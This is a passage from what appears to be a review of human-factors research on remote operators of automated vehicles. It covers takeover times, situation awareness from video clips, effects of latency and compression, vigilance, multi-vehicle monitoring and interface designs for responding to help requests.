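These figures do not show that the driver knows what is around the car. In a simulator study by Gold and colleagues, drivers looked up from another task after about half a second and had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds, but did not check their mirrors until about 3 seconds. An alarm is enough to make a practised driver reach for the wheel, whatever the traffic is doing. A driver who acts after 1 second has seen at most 1 second of traffic, and participants in the second Delft experiment who had seen only that much made poor decisions.

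Drivers' behavior after taking control also suggests that understanding comes later. In a study by Gold and colleagues, drivers warned 5 seconds before they would reach a stationary object braked and steered more abruptly than drivers warned 7 seconds before. Mok and colleagues found that few drivers with only 2 seconds' warning got through a hazardous situation safely. Other simulator research suggests that a driver's control of the car may take 20 to 40 seconds to settle fully.

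Zeeb and colleagues came closest to separating how drivers get physically ready to drive from how they come to understand the traffic situation. Drivers in their study quickly looked at the road and put their hands on the wheel, but those who had been busy with another task were worse at processing the traffic situation and at keeping to the centre of the lane.

The same caution applies to remote operators. A click 2 seconds after a request shows that somebody is at the desk, but the operator may only be opening another camera view. Takeover time alone therefore does not distinguish a fast, well-informed operator from one who acts before looking.

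### Watching a real road on a screen

Animated motorway scenes lack most of what makes a street difficult to understand. Mutzenich and colleagues used film of real roads in their verbal-report study of ten drivers, none of whom had trained as an operator. The silent clips showed motorways, main roads, country lanes and residential streets, and each participant saw half of them with a rear view in the top left corner.

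In their descriptions, all ten untrained viewers noted that the van ahead in one clip belonged to a parcel company, which helped them predict that it would stop. However, a minority did not mention a refuse truck left on the verge of a country road, although the researchers considered it obvious. One participant reported 90 per cent less than another. Differences in how much people talk probably explain part of that gap, but not all of it, since some participants consistently described the road and others the vehicles.

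Participants often commented on how fast the car was going, and here too, some misjudged it. One thought there was time to get through a green light, and the researchers point out that a remote driver who thought the same might have accelerated.

People's answers also depended on the question. When the researchers asked what was happening, hazards made up 1 per cent of the items mentioned, and pedestrians and other road users outside vehicles made up 5 per cent. When they asked what would happen next, hazards rose to 19 per cent. These shares partly reflect what was in the clips, but they fit Neisser's view that expectations direct what people look for.

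The rear view had no clear effect on the descriptions. One participant ignored it at first because they did not know what it was. With ten participants, the study was very unlikely to detect a small effect.

In the doctoral thesis *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, Mutzenich (2022) put the same question to a much larger group. The analysis covered 94 drivers who watched 16 clips, with or without a rear view and with or without road sound. After each clip they typed answers to three questions, about what was there, what it meant and what would happen next. They got about half of the answers right, with similar scores on all three questions. When Mutzenich counted only the correct answers that participants were confident about, scores fell by more than a quarter, so some of the correct answers were probably guesses.

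Participants scored slightly lower when the rear view was present, contrary to what Mutzenich had expected. Sound made no difference to their scores. Neither result is a good reason to remove a rear camera or a microphone, because the questions had to be answerable in every condition, so none concerned anything behind the car or anything that could only be heard. The rear-view inset also covered a corner of the front view, and the microphone was on the bonnet, where it picked up more wind than a person inside would hear. The lower scores do suggest that an extra feed can take up an operator's attention when it contains nothing they need.

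Another experiment in the thesis is closer to a real request for remote assistance. Fifty-two drivers looked around 360-degree films shot from a stationary car and decided whether it should go left, right, forward or back. The films showed problems such as closed gates, diversions, dead ends and a scooter in the road. Participants turned their heads to look around when using a headset, and dragged the picture with a mouse when using an ordinary screen. Decisions took 20 per cent less time with the headset than on the screen, and participants were more than twice as likely to be right.

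The headset's advantage may come more from making it easier to look around than from a feeling of being in the street. Looking around can take up much of an operator's time. In early field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles that Mutzenich cites, operators who met a problem first used the cameras to inspect the surroundings, which added a fixed 18 seconds before the vehicle could move again. Many commercial workstations avoid some of this delay by showing several directions at once, on as many as six screens. The experiment did not include such a display, so the headset might have a smaller advantage over a real workstation.

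### Driving compared with watching

Lu and colleagues report that participants in an experiment by Mackenzie and Harris (2015) detected hazards more slowly when driving themselves than when passively watching a video. This suggests that remote assistants and monitors, who do not steer, are not necessarily slower to notice hazards than active drivers. The likely reason, according to Mutzenich, is that driving demands attention, which may leave less of it for searching the scene. A driver also has to keep looking ahead to stay in the lane, while a viewer can look elsewhere.

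In an older experiment by Gugerty (1997), participants either controlled an animated car with the arrow keys of a keyboard or travelled in it as passengers. They remembered the hazardous cars better when they were in control.

The two results are compatible, because noticing a hazard quickly is different from remembering where it was. Steering may make people search less widely but attend more closely to the cars they could hit. If so, a remote monitor might spot a cyclist on a side street before a driver would, but be less sure a moment later how close the cyclist was. This is a conjecture based on two laboratory experiments, and in one of them participants steered with a keyboard.

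A remote assistant who only gives advice may share the passive viewer's advantage, but a remote driver also has to steer, which takes as much attention as it does for a driver in the car.

The advantage also most plausibly applies to someone who has been following the scene. An operator who has just connected is more like the drivers in the study by Samuel and colleagues, who needed 8 seconds to match their own performance as active drivers. On this evidence, joining the scene late hinders an operator more than not steering does.

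### What clips cannot show

In a clip experiment, the researcher decides what people see and for how long, whereas an operator can switch cameras, replay the last minute or keep the vehicle where it is until the scene is clear. The second part of the 2020 Delft experiment gave participants some control by letting them stop a clip as soon as they had decided what to do, which they often did before it ended. They rated the longer hazard clips at 50 to 60 out of 100 for danger, compared with 70 to 80 when they had to watch to the end. They had seen the clips before, which may explain part of the change. But Lu and colleagues also point out that people who can act early keep the danger from coming close, so they face an easier scene than in the full clip.

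Mistakes in these experiments have no consequences. A participant who steers into an occupied lane goes on to the next question. This could make participants more willing to guess than an operator with passengers on board would be.

Participants are also ready for the task, whereas a real request may catch a remote operator unprepared. In the 2017 experiment, participants looked at a cross on the screen for 5 seconds before each clip and knew they would have to place the cars afterwards. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their figures may underestimate the time drivers need, since their participants were neither drowsy nor busy with something else. The figures probably underestimate the time remote operators need as well.

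Experience, however, could shorten these times. The Delft participants were mostly in their twenties, and the more frequent drivers among them made smaller errors in placing cars and judging speeds. Trained operators, who look at such scenes every working day, might therefore need less than 7 seconds, but none of these experiments included them.

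## Experiments with delayed and incomplete sensor feeds

The clips in those experiments arrived complete and on time, whereas the feed from a real vehicle is delayed and leaves out some of what a person in the car would see, hear and feel.

Picture latency is the delay before an event appears on the screen, and command latency is the delay before the car responds to a command. Their sum, total latency, is how long remote drivers wait to see the effect of their own actions.

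### Constant delay

Suppose a remotely driven car drifts to the left. The driver sees the drift late, steers right, and for a moment sees no effect. If the driver then steers further, both corrections reach the car and it swings too far the other way. A simple equation describes the problem:

de/dt = −K · e(t − τ)

In this equation, e is the car's sideways error, K is how strongly the driver corrects it (per second), and τ is the total lag between an error and its correction, including the driver's reaction time. If K times τ is below about 0.37, the error dies away smoothly. Between 0.37 and 1.57 the car weaves, with each swing smaller than the last, and above 1.57 the swings grow. If the driver's own lag is 0.2 seconds, a total latency of 0.5 seconds raises τ to 0.7 seconds, and corrections have to be 3.5 times gentler to avoid weaving. Real steering is more complicated, but the equation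 shows why no single latency limit is safe for every task, since gentle corrections are enough on a straight road but not in a slalom.

The often-cited claim that 300 milliseconds makes remote driving dangerous goes back to a 2019 experiment, which Neumeier (2023) describes in full in *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday’s Traffic Scenarios*. Twenty-eight people who had never driven remotely sat at three monitors with a steering wheel and pedals. They drove a simulated car through a slalom, along a winding road and into a parking space. The researchers delayed the picture by 0, 150 or 300 milliseconds and the commands by the same amount. The simulator added another 67, so total latency was 67, 367 or 667 milliseconds. The condition labelled 300 milliseconds therefore had more than twice that latency, and the middle condition was the closest to a total of 300.

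In the slalom, the typical speed fell from 20 km/h to 18 and then 15 as latency increased, and both conditions with added delay were significantly slower than the one without. Weaving, measured as the spread of the car's position in its lane, increased significantly only at 667 milliseconds, by about a third. The result for weaving was the same on the winding road. In the parking task, latency made no significant difference to any measure.

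These data do not establish a threshold at 300 milliseconds, because the experiment tested only three widely spaced levels and the effect depended on the task. The tracks also had no other traffic, so the experiment could show worse steering but not danger. The researchers write in one place that about 300 milliseconds already worsened driving, and in another that driving at that level was "acceptably good". In conference slides from the same year, *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks*, Neumeier (2019) listed 300 milliseconds as tolerable.

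Lim, Hwang and colleagues (2025) later tested more levels of delay in *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System*. They had 20 people steer a simulated car through a double lane change between cones, five times at each of seven command latencies from 0 to 900 milliseconds. The researchers conclude that performance holds up to 300 milliseconds and then declines, but their statistical comparisons point to a later change. The average distance from the ideal path was about a fifth greater at 400 milliseconds than with no delay, which was not a significant increase, and about 60 per cent greater at 500, which was. They also report that participants hit more cones beyond 300 milliseconds.

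People do not reliably slow down when there is latency, though that is the obvious way to cope with it. Neumeier's participants did slow down. In another slalom experiment, Blissing and Bruzelius, in *Effects of visual latency on vehicle driving behavior*, found that drivers with a delayed picture steered more and left wider safety margins but kept their speed. In the lane-change experiment, participants took longer at moderate delays but sped up again at the longest ones. Lim and colleagues think these participants had begun to put finishing ahead of safety. The system may therefore have to make drivers slow down, and Neumeier proposes an algorithm that recommends a lower speed as latency rises.

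Unlike these tasks, the three simulator experiments that Jernberg and Andersson (2025) report in *Operating in the Unknown* included sudden hazards. They had 114 participants in all. On a course through town and country, a child ran out from behind a bus, cyclists held up traffic and cars pulled out in front. Total latency ranged from 74 to 289 milliseconds, and most participants did not know that it changed between laps. Only three of them said they noticed a delay, and two of those three raced cars in online competitions. The researchers judge latency of up to 289 milliseconds manageable after a short learning period, even with unexpected events.

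That judgement is based mainly on what participants said, and the hazards appeared at the same places on every lap, so participants could learn where to expect them. On the last lap, one participant braked from memory wherever a car had pulled out before. A remote operator on an unfamiliar street could not do this.

Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026), in *Driving Through the Network*, used situations closer to those in which an automated vehicle might request help. Their 25 participants drove a simulated car past road works, a box rolling into the road and passengers getting off a bus. The simulator had a total latency of 413 milliseconds before the researchers added any delay, which is more than Neumeier's middle condition. With 300 milliseconds added instead of 100, participants made more steering corrections. They also crashed about 2.3 times as often, but crashes were so rare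 that the true figure could be anywhere from 0.7 to 7.6 times, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra delay caused crashes.

Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies comes from how they label their conditions.

| Experiment | Delay as labelled | Total latency | Result at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neumeier | 300 ms each way | 667 ms | More weaving, but no effect on parking |
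| Lim and colleagues | 300 ms | At least 300 ms | No significant loss of accuracy |
| Jernberg and Andersson, simulators | 200 ms added | 289 ms | Manageable, in the researchers' judgement |
| Jernberg and Andersson, real vehicle | 340 ms added | 495 ms | Most participants noticed a change |
| Trautmannsheimer and colleagues | 300 ms added | About 700 ms | More steering corrections |

The meaning of the labels also gets lost when other papers cite the experiments. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues describe Neumeier's experiment as a comparison of 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds of delay, with clear harm at 300, but people in the 300-millisecond condition were driving with a delay of 667 milliseconds.

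Tests of automated controllers need to be considered separately from the human experiments. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) ran a lane-keeping program 180 times in simulation. When they raised picture latency from 150 to 225 milliseconds, the share of routes it completed fell from 100 per cent to below 50. No such sharp threshold appeared in the human experiments. The program's limit is weak evidence of where people's limits lie, because it aimed for a constant 30 km/h with fixed settings and they deliberately gave it no means of compensating for latency, whereas people may allow wider margins or slow down.

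### Latency on a real car

Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025), in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, fitted a Kia with remote controls and tested it over a commercial 5G network in Luxembourg City. Video took 202 milliseconds on average to reach the operator's screen, and sometimes more than 300. Sending a command and receiving its acknowledgement took only 47 milliseconds, but the car's steering could take up to 750 milliseconds to follow the operator's wheel, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 10 metres.

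The researchers made an engineering judgement, based on the measured delays, that the system was safe only below 20 km/h. They did not test drivers at different speeds to see when mistakes began, so the figure is not a measured limit of human performance.

The 750-millisecond figure also calls for some caution. Members of the same team put magnets on both steering wheels and timed when each passed a sensor (Provost, Hawlader and colleagues, 2025, *Motion-to-Motion Latency Measurement Framework for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*). Median command latency was between 768 and 931 milliseconds. They then replaced the magnets with gyroscopes, which detect when a wheel begins to turn. With the car parked, they measured a median command latency of 311 milliseconds over 5G (Provost, Hawlader and colleagues, 2026, *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous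 Vehicle Teleoperation*). Picture latency was 190 milliseconds, for a total of about 500. They say hesitations in the wheel's movement could have inflated the older figures.

The newer method better measures when the car starts to respond. But to avoid a cyclist, a remote driver also needs the wheel to turn far enough, which takes longer, so the older figures may still reflect a real delay.

In the 2026 measurements, the steering mechanism accounted for about 270 milliseconds of latency and the camera for about 120, although the researchers estimated both by subtracting what they could measure from the total. The network took only about 10 milliseconds for commands and 15 for video, and total latency was 18 milliseconds longer over 4G than over 5G. On this car, a faster camera and steering mechanism would reduce latency much more than a faster network would, at least where the signal is good.

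### Varying delay

A driver can learn to compensate for a constant delay by steering earlier, but if the delay keeps changing, the same timing will be too early on one bend and too late on the next. Mobile coverage makes some variation likely. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (Cauchi, Solida and colleagues, 2026) compared 5G with short-range roadside radio by sending the same video over both from a moving car in Modena. The radio was faster for 96.7 per cent of the data packets compared, but it dropped out when the car left the roadside units' coverage area. A system that switches between the two could therefore have a varying delay even if the delay on each link were constant.

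The evidence that variation in delay harms driving is weaker than the argument for it. Neumeier's 28 participants also drove a road on which the delay changed from section to section, between 0 and 250 milliseconds each way. They weaved significantly more there than on the winding road with no added delay, but not significantly more than on the winding road with constant delay. The difference between the roads could have hidden an effect or created one. Neumeier could not confirm earlier findings that constant delay is easier to drive with, and warns against reading much into the result.

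Participants rated the varying delay and the longest constant delay as equally mentally demanding, although the varying delay was never that long. Seventeen of the 28 complained that the delay was unpredictable. This mental demand may make drivers worse at noticing hazards even if their steering doesn't suffer, because concentrating on controlling the car may leave them less attention for the pavement.

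### Coarse pictures and low frame rates

When a mobile connection slows down, the system has to send less data. It can compress each picture more heavily, which removes fine detail and low-contrast features first, or it can send fewer pictures per second. At 20 pictures per second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves 0.7 metres between one picture and the next. At lower rates it moves further between pictures, and the operator has to judge the speed of a crossing pedestrian from only a few images.

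In *Quantifying the Influence of Image Quality on Operator Reaction Times*, Hoffmann, Willert and colleagues tested whether compression slows reactions to moving obstacles. They varied the quantiser, a compression setting where a higher number means a coarser picture. According to Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, participants reacted significantly more slowly at settings of 44 and 50, and judged both unsuitable for remote driving. At 36 they began to notice a loss of quality, but their reactions did not slow measurably. People can apparently notice a deteriorating picture before it slows their reactions, which would give a careful operator time to slow down or stop.

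Trautmannsheimer and colleagues combined video compression with delay. Video at 2,000 kilobits per second with 300 milliseconds of added delay changed average speed by no more than 2 km/h compared with the best feed. Speed fell when they cut the video to 500 kilobits per second with the same delay. They found no reliable effect of compression on crashes. They also report that they could detect strain from heart rate before driving got worse, but their published estimates show both heart rate and the time between beats increasing. A faster heart has less time between beats, so this result needs checking before anyone uses it to design an alarm.

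The scene may matter as much as the compression. In an online survey, Neumeier showed 70 people short clips of real roads at five levels of quality and asked whether they could drive remotely with that picture. At least one level was rated good enough for eight of the ten scenes, but no level was good enough for a suburban street on a rainy night or a motorway in rain at dawn or dusk, even at about 6,000 kilobits per second. A faster connection cannot restore what darkness and rain have hidden from the camera. The results are opinions about clips, some of which received as few as ten ratings, and viewers may feel confident about a picture in which they have missed a cyclist.

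Neumeier also tried saving data by having software keep the lane ahead and any objects it recognised sharp while blurring the rest of the image. Participants in a small study found the result good enough for remote driving. But the blur would cover anything the software failed to recognise, which is where an operator's independent check is most valuable. It might also cover the gap between two parked vans, since a latent hazard is often not an object.

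The survey and the simulator experiment by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues both kept the frame rate at 20 frames per second, so neither tested its effect. However, Neumeier found that recordings made at 10 frames per second looked sluggish, and chose 20 after trying several settings on five people.

### Narrow views and lost senses

A wide camera view can include a cyclist whom a narrow view would miss, but it spreads the same number of pixels over more of the street. Suppose a picture 1,920 pixels wide covers 60 degrees. A child 1.2 metres tall and 50 metres away is then about 44 pixels high. If the picture covers 170 degrees, like the camera in Luxembourg, the child shrinks to about 15 pixels, and heavy compression could remove most of those. A very wide lens also bends straight lines and distorts the edges of the picture, where pedestrians step off the pavement.

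Headsets offer one way around this compromise, because the operator can turn to look at part of a wide scene in more detail. Mutzenich found an advantage for headsets with films from a stationary car. Georg and colleagues in Munich compared headsets with conventional monitors in test drives. They also evaluated several ways of displaying the video, as Majstorović and colleagues note. Driving is a harder test for a headset, because a driver who turns to look at a side street still has to keep the car in its lane. The advantage Mutzenich found may therefore help remote assistants more than remote drivers.

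The loss of depth on a flat monitor mainly affects judgements of distance, such as whether a gap is wide enough or how soon a pedestrian will reach the kerb. The delay experiments cannot show how much this matters. Neumeier's participants parked equally well with and without added delay, but they all used flat monitors, so the loss of depth was the same in every condition.

The same problem applies to missing motion. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues used a fixed seat for every drive, so no participant felt braking or cornering. The Luxembourg team mounted its operator's seat on a moving platform that imitates these forces, but did not compare driving with the platform on and off. Some of Jernberg and Andersson's participants blamed their difficulties on stiff brakes or a sensitive steering wheel, which hints at why motion might matter. A driver in the car would feel when the brakes took hold,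 and so might find it easier to tell a late response from a weak one.

Without sound, remote operators lose warnings of hazards that are outside the camera view. Mutzenich compared road films with and without sound, and the results suggest that road noise adds little to a clear picture. However, the comparison could not show whether a siren would help an operator find an ambulance behind the car.

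### How operators fill the gaps

An operator's front camera might show a parked van with a blurred patch beside it. The patch could be a shadow, a bin or a child. A side camera may show it from another angle, and a replay may show whether somebody walked behind the van a few seconds earlier. A map can show a school entrance nearby, although the street may have changed since the survey.

Laser sensors can restore some of the depth information lost in video, because they measure distance directly and work in the dark. Majstorović and colleagues describe a 2013 system that combined video with a map of occupied and free space made from laser measurements. In another system, the operator sees the objects the vehicle has detected in a three-dimensional scene overlaid with the video. If the laser map shows something solid where the video shows a shadow, the operator knows to look again. But if the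 software has missed a child who appears as a blurred patch in the video, the clean graphic may make that patch look like empty road.

Some displays also compensate for latency. One design draws the car and the moving objects around it at their predicted current positions. This works while a pedestrian keeps walking, but if she stops or turns back, the display briefly shows her in the wrong place. The prediction also leaves out anyone the system has not detected.

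Operators fill any remaining gaps with what they expect to see. This is often useful. Most drivers who see a ball roll out from behind a van, for example, expect a child to follow. But operators can also "see" things that are not there. Some viewers told Mutzenich and colleagues about flashing headlights and indicators that were not in the films, even though the video was clear. A blurred picture leaves more room for this kind of mistake.

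People make similar mistakes about the feed itself. Nine of Neumeier's 28 participants complained of unpredictable delays when the delay was constant and at its longest, and three did so when the researchers had added no delay. Jernberg and Andersson's participants often attributed changes in latency to other causes. Those who had the longest delay on their last laps tended to say they were tired, while those whose delay became shorter tended to say they had improved. An operator who blames tiredness for a failing connection may try to concentrate harder when it would be better to slow down. Displaying the current latency would remove the need to guess.

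### What practice can improve

People can adapt to a short, constant delay, at least for steering. In one of the Swedish simulator experiments, 26 participants knew exactly how much latency they had and 26 did not. Both groups adjusted their driving to a similar extent, so adaptation does not depend on knowing about the delay. But everyone drove the same course repeatedly, which makes it hard to separate getting used to the latency from learning the road.

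Ordinary driving experience seems to help only when the delay is short. In the lane-change experiment, the four people with more than ten years' experience followed the path more accurately than the others when there was little or no delay. At 900 milliseconds, they did about as badly as the ten least experienced drivers. These groups are tiny, but the result fits the equation for weaving, because skill can make a driver's corrections gentler and better timed but cannot reduce the delay in the picture.

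Practice helps less when the delay varies, because the driver can't know how early to steer. Practice cannot restore detail that compression has removed, but it may teach operators how a pedestrian looks in a coarse picture or when to stop trusting the picture. These experiments did not follow anyone long enough to find out. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), an analysis of 183 times safety drivers in Las Vegas had to intervene, recommends targeted training for remote drivers.

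### Noticing a hazard and steering round it

None of these delay experiments separates noticing a hazard from controlling the car. The slaloms and lane changes contained no hidden hazards. In the experiments with sudden hazards, participants were also steering, so a late swerve could mean that they saw the hazard late or that the car responded late. *Effects of simulated time delay on teleoperators' performance in inter-urban conditions*, in which 72 people had to respond when the car ahead braked suddenly, has the same limitation. Hoffmann and colleagues come closer by measuring reaction time, but that also includes the time taken to choose a response and carry it out.

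The distinction matters because the defects should affect the two abilities differently. With a constant picture latency of 200 milliseconds, a pedestrian is still visible, but she has walked about 30 centimetres by the time the supervisor sees her. This is rarely important for a remote assistant advising a stationary car, but it delays every correction a remote driver makes.

A video feed with low resolution or a narrow field of view can hide a pedestrian from both a remote driver and a remote assistant. The assistant has more time to look, but that does not help if the pedestrian is not visible. To measure how feed quality affects hazard perception separately from steering, researchers could let an automated system drive, give people feeds of different quality and ask them only to point out hazards. Viewers of Mutzenich's clips and of the latent-hazard clips of Vlakveld and colleagues do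 not steer, so researchers would only need to degrade the video.

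## Simulator studies of monitoring and choosing an action

Viewers in a test of that kind would know that a hazard was coming, whereas an operator at work may watch for an hour without needing to act, then receive a request and have to choose an action within a minute or so. Simulator studies of remote operation cover the request and the choice of action reasonably well but hardly cover the long wait before it.

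### Waiting for a request

Vigilance, the ability to keep noticing important signals during a long watch, tends to fade. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) defines the vigilance decrement as a decline over time in the likelihood that someone watching continuously will spot a rare but relevant event. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) attributes it to limited mental resources, because staying alert is hard work even when little is happening. The survey also links passive monitoring of automated systems to boredom and discusses complacency, in which people check a system less often than they should.

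Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, cite a rail accident as an extreme example of distraction. In Bad Aibling, Germany, a train controller was distracted by a game on his phone, and two trains collided on a single track, killing twelve people.

The vigilance decrement in remote operators of road vehicles is inferred from studies of other monitoring work. The main simulator experiments could hardly have detected it. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), hazards moved towards the participant's vehicle about ten seconds into each trial. In Schrank and colleagues' experiment, the vehicle needed help after 25 seconds. A study at the Swedish truck maker Scania lasted about an hour and a half, but the researchers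 staged five kinds of event in that time and did not report a comparison of early and late performance.

The closest evidence comes from people inside cars. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2024) reports a test-track experiment that recorded people's brain activity, and its title gives the main result. A remote supervisor feels no motion and hears little of the road, so the job could be even duller, but a control centre can rotate its staff every hour.

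The vigilance decrement matters more for a monitor who has to notice trouble unaided than for an assistant at a service such as Waymo's, who responds to requests. If a vehicle misreads a scene and doesn't request help, only a monitor can catch the error. Such errors should be rare, and people get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch.

Checking that a remote monitor is awake may not help much. Railways have long used pedals or buttons that drivers must press at intervals. According to *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue*, drivers can learn to respond so automatically that they pass the check even when their awareness has deteriorated. The same could happen to a remote monitor who has to click a button every few minutes to confirm they are present.

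Companies also have a financial reason to give operators other work while they wait. Wolf and Diermeyer (2025) interviewed nine specialists in remote operation for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*. One said that remote operation is profitable only if operators use their waiting time for other tasks, such as monitoring the fleet. These tasks may relieve boredom, but they divide the operator's attention.

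### Watching several vehicles

In the Swedish study (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ROADS*), 15 people monitored ten automated trucks and dealt with five events. All 15 worked for Scania, and at least 11 of them developed automated or remotely operated vehicles. After an introduction of about 15 minutes, they had to keep the trucks evenly spaced between two freight hubs and respond to alerts, while saying aloud what they were thinking.

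Several participants missed alerts, even though each alert made a sound and appeared in three places on the screen. A banner at the top disappeared after a few seconds, and the researchers concluded that operators need prominent alerts they have to confirm. Participants asked for alerts ranked by priority, so they would know when to drop one task for another. Several said they could monitor ten trucks without difficulty as long as nothing else went wrong at the same time. They worried about several trucks needing help at once, and some expected the job to become boring.

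In one event, trucks slowed down at road works without triggering an alert, and the only sign was a delay shown in the list of vehicles. This was the closest the study came to testing whether people notice trouble for themselves. Participants did not have to do anything about the road works, so the event tested diagnosis more than action. Their median workload rating was slightly higher for this event than for most others, but the differences between events were not statistically significant.

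The participants mostly monitored a schedule, relying on a diagram of the trucks' spacing and making little use of the map. Watching ten roads for hazards would be much harder. Someone who looked at each camera feed in turn for five seconds would leave every truck unwatched for 45 seconds at a time, and a truck at 80 km/h travels a kilometre in 45 seconds. Five seconds is also less than the seven seconds that Lu and colleagues' participants needed to count the cars in a motorway scene. One person watching ten vehicles therefore has to depend on alerts for most hazards.

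Colley and colleagues tested what happens when several vehicles request help at once. Their 23 participants were 18 to 28 years old and had no experience of remote operation. Between one and four simulated cars approached road works on a three-lane road, and participants had two minutes to guide them all through. With more cars, participants missed more requests and left each car waiting longer. Their average workload rating rose from 5.5 out of 20 with one car to 7.8 with two and 9.5 with four.

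Eye tracking showed that when participants had two or more requests, they spent a little over 60 per cent of their viewing time on the car they were guiding, about 30 per cent on the feed from a second car, and only a few per cent on the list of waiting requests. So they hardly looked at the third and fourth cars until they opened those requests.

The researchers suggest that one to three simultaneous requests may be a suitable range. This range is generous for real work, because their participants were fresh and every request concerned the same kind of road works.

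Even when requests arrive separately, waiting times can grow quickly with the size of the fleet. Suppose requests arrive at random and the operator takes the same time, S, to deal with each one. If the operator is busy for a share ρ of the time, the average wait before the operator can start on a new request is approximately

W = ρS / 2(1 − ρ)

The figures below are based on an assumed two requests for help per vehicle per hour and 50 seconds per request, which is close to the time Schrank and colleagues measured for some tasks.

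| Vehicles per operator | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 10 s |
| 20 | 56% | 31 s |
| 30 | 83% | 125 s |

Tripling the number of vehicles makes the average wait about 13 times as long. Real requests cluster, since one closed road can stop several vehicles, and this would lengthen waits, but having several operators share the queue would shorten them. The request rate is an assumption, and real staffing ratios depend heavily on how often a company's vehicles need help.

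### A second task during a request

At the German Aerospace Center, Schrank and colleagues studied divided attention more directly. Their 34 participants had the engineering qualifications that German law requires of remote supervisors of driverless vehicles. They sat at seven screens and helped a simulated shuttle bus that had stopped at a puddle reflecting the surrounding buildings, behind a parked vehicle, or at a closed road.

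In some trials, participants also heard a digit every five seconds and had to say whether it matched the previous one or, in a harder version, the one before that. This memory task represented other work, such as a request from a second vehicle. Participants took about 6 to 8 seconds to accept a request, and the memory task did not significantly change that time. The next table gives the average time from accepting a request to completing it.

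| What the operator did | No memory task | Easier memory task | Harder memory task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared the shuttle to drive through the puddle | 33 s | 29 s | 34 s |
| Set waypoints around the parked vehicle | 51 s | 47 s | 54 s |
| Chose another route | 46 s | 45 s | 54 s |

On average, people took about 7 seconds longer with the harder memory task than with the easier one. Neither time differed significantly from the time without a memory task. However, everyone did the trials without a memory task first, so practice may have hidden part of the slowdown from adding one.

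The extra load showed more clearly in participants' own ratings. Their average self-rated awareness fell from 7.6 with no memory task to 6.0 with the harder task, on a scale from −5 to 13. Their workload ratings rose from 6.5 to 10.3 on a scale from 1 to 21. A control centre that measured only how quickly its staff accept requests would miss these effects, because accepting a request takes one click and little thought.

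The researchers measured times and ratings, but not how often participants gave the shuttle a wrong instruction. Participants had rehearsed all three problems, and the workstation displayed a suggested type of action, such as giving clearance. The experiment therefore shows how long people take to handle a familiar request, but not whether they would notice that the usual response was unsafe.

### Five ways to respond

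Once operators have looked at the scene, the interface determines how they can respond. Each kind of response requires them to perceive different things and makes different mistakes likely. The errors in the table follow from what each task involves, and experiments have measured only some of them.

| Response | What the operator must perceive correctly | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | The object in question and anything nearby that makes the answer unsafe | Answering the question correctly but missing a danger it does not mention |
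| Approving a proposed path | Whether the whole path is clear and likely to stay clear | Accepting the proposal without checking it |
| Setting waypoints | Where each point lies on the road and what is between the points | Choosing safe points with an unsafe stretch between them |
| Drawing a path | The edges of the free space along the whole line | Drawing imprecisely, or neglecting other vehicles while drawing |
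| Driving directly | Distances, speeds and the space on every side, continuously | Hitting something outside the camera view, or correcting too late |

**Answering a question.** In the German study's puddle case, which looks like the easiest, the operator has to see that the obstacle is only water and clear the shuttle to continue. But a camera cannot show how deep the water is, and a question about the puddle may keep the operator from looking at the pedestrian waiting beside it, as Neisser's account would predict. A wrong answer can have serious consequences on a real road, as the school-bus case at Waymo showed.

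**Approving a path.** In the Scania study, a bathtub blocked part of the road, and participants could accept or decline the truck's proposed route, which crossed the line at the edge of its lane. Some participants reported a low workload because they accepted the system's suggestion without much concern about whether it was right. The researchers saw this as possible over-reliance. A low workload may therefore be a warning sign when the operator is supposed to check the system independently.

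Colley and colleagues compared three ways of directing a car through road works: choosing a path, setting waypoints, and drawing a path with the mouse. Each car had to travel 600 metres, which took at least three choices of path, seven sets of waypoints or ten drawn lines at the initial zoom level, although participants could zoom out. Choosing a path was the easiest, with an average workload of 6.1 out of 20, compared with 8.0 for waypoints and 9.7 for drawing. It also left cars waiting for the shortest time.

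These results support choosing a path as long as the car can compute a good one. At least one suitable path was always available, so the study could not show how often people would approve a path when every proposal was bad. That situation is likely when a car needs help because it has misread the road. The simulator also had no latency. The researchers recommend waypoints as a fallback.

**Setting waypoints.** In the Colley experiment, software calculated the car's movement between waypoints, so the operator had to judge stretches of road that they had not marked. In the German study, the way around the parked vehicle used the oncoming lane, which makes timing a problem too. Participants took about 51 seconds to complete that task, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 700 metres in that time. A lane that was empty when the operator first looked could have traffic in it by the time the shuttle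 pulled out, so the shuttle still has to check the lane itself.

**Drawing a path.** Participants in the Colley experiment missed the most requests when they had to draw paths for four cars. Whether participants drew paths or set waypoints, cars also strayed on average over a third further from the centre of the lane than with proposed paths. Part of that difference arose because the software's forward paths already followed the lanes. Straying was also not necessarily dangerous, because the cars avoided collisions on their own. Majstorović and colleagues class this kind of control as remote driving, but the experimenters treated it as remote assistance because the car managed its own speed.

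**Driving directly.** Scania's participants had to steer a truck to a loading bay. Several found this stressful, mainly because the narrow camera view did not show enough of the truck's surroundings. Participants found it natural to switch between monitoring, assisting and driving, but while driving they hardly used the other camera views, which were at the workstation for monitoring and assistance.

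### What operators want to see

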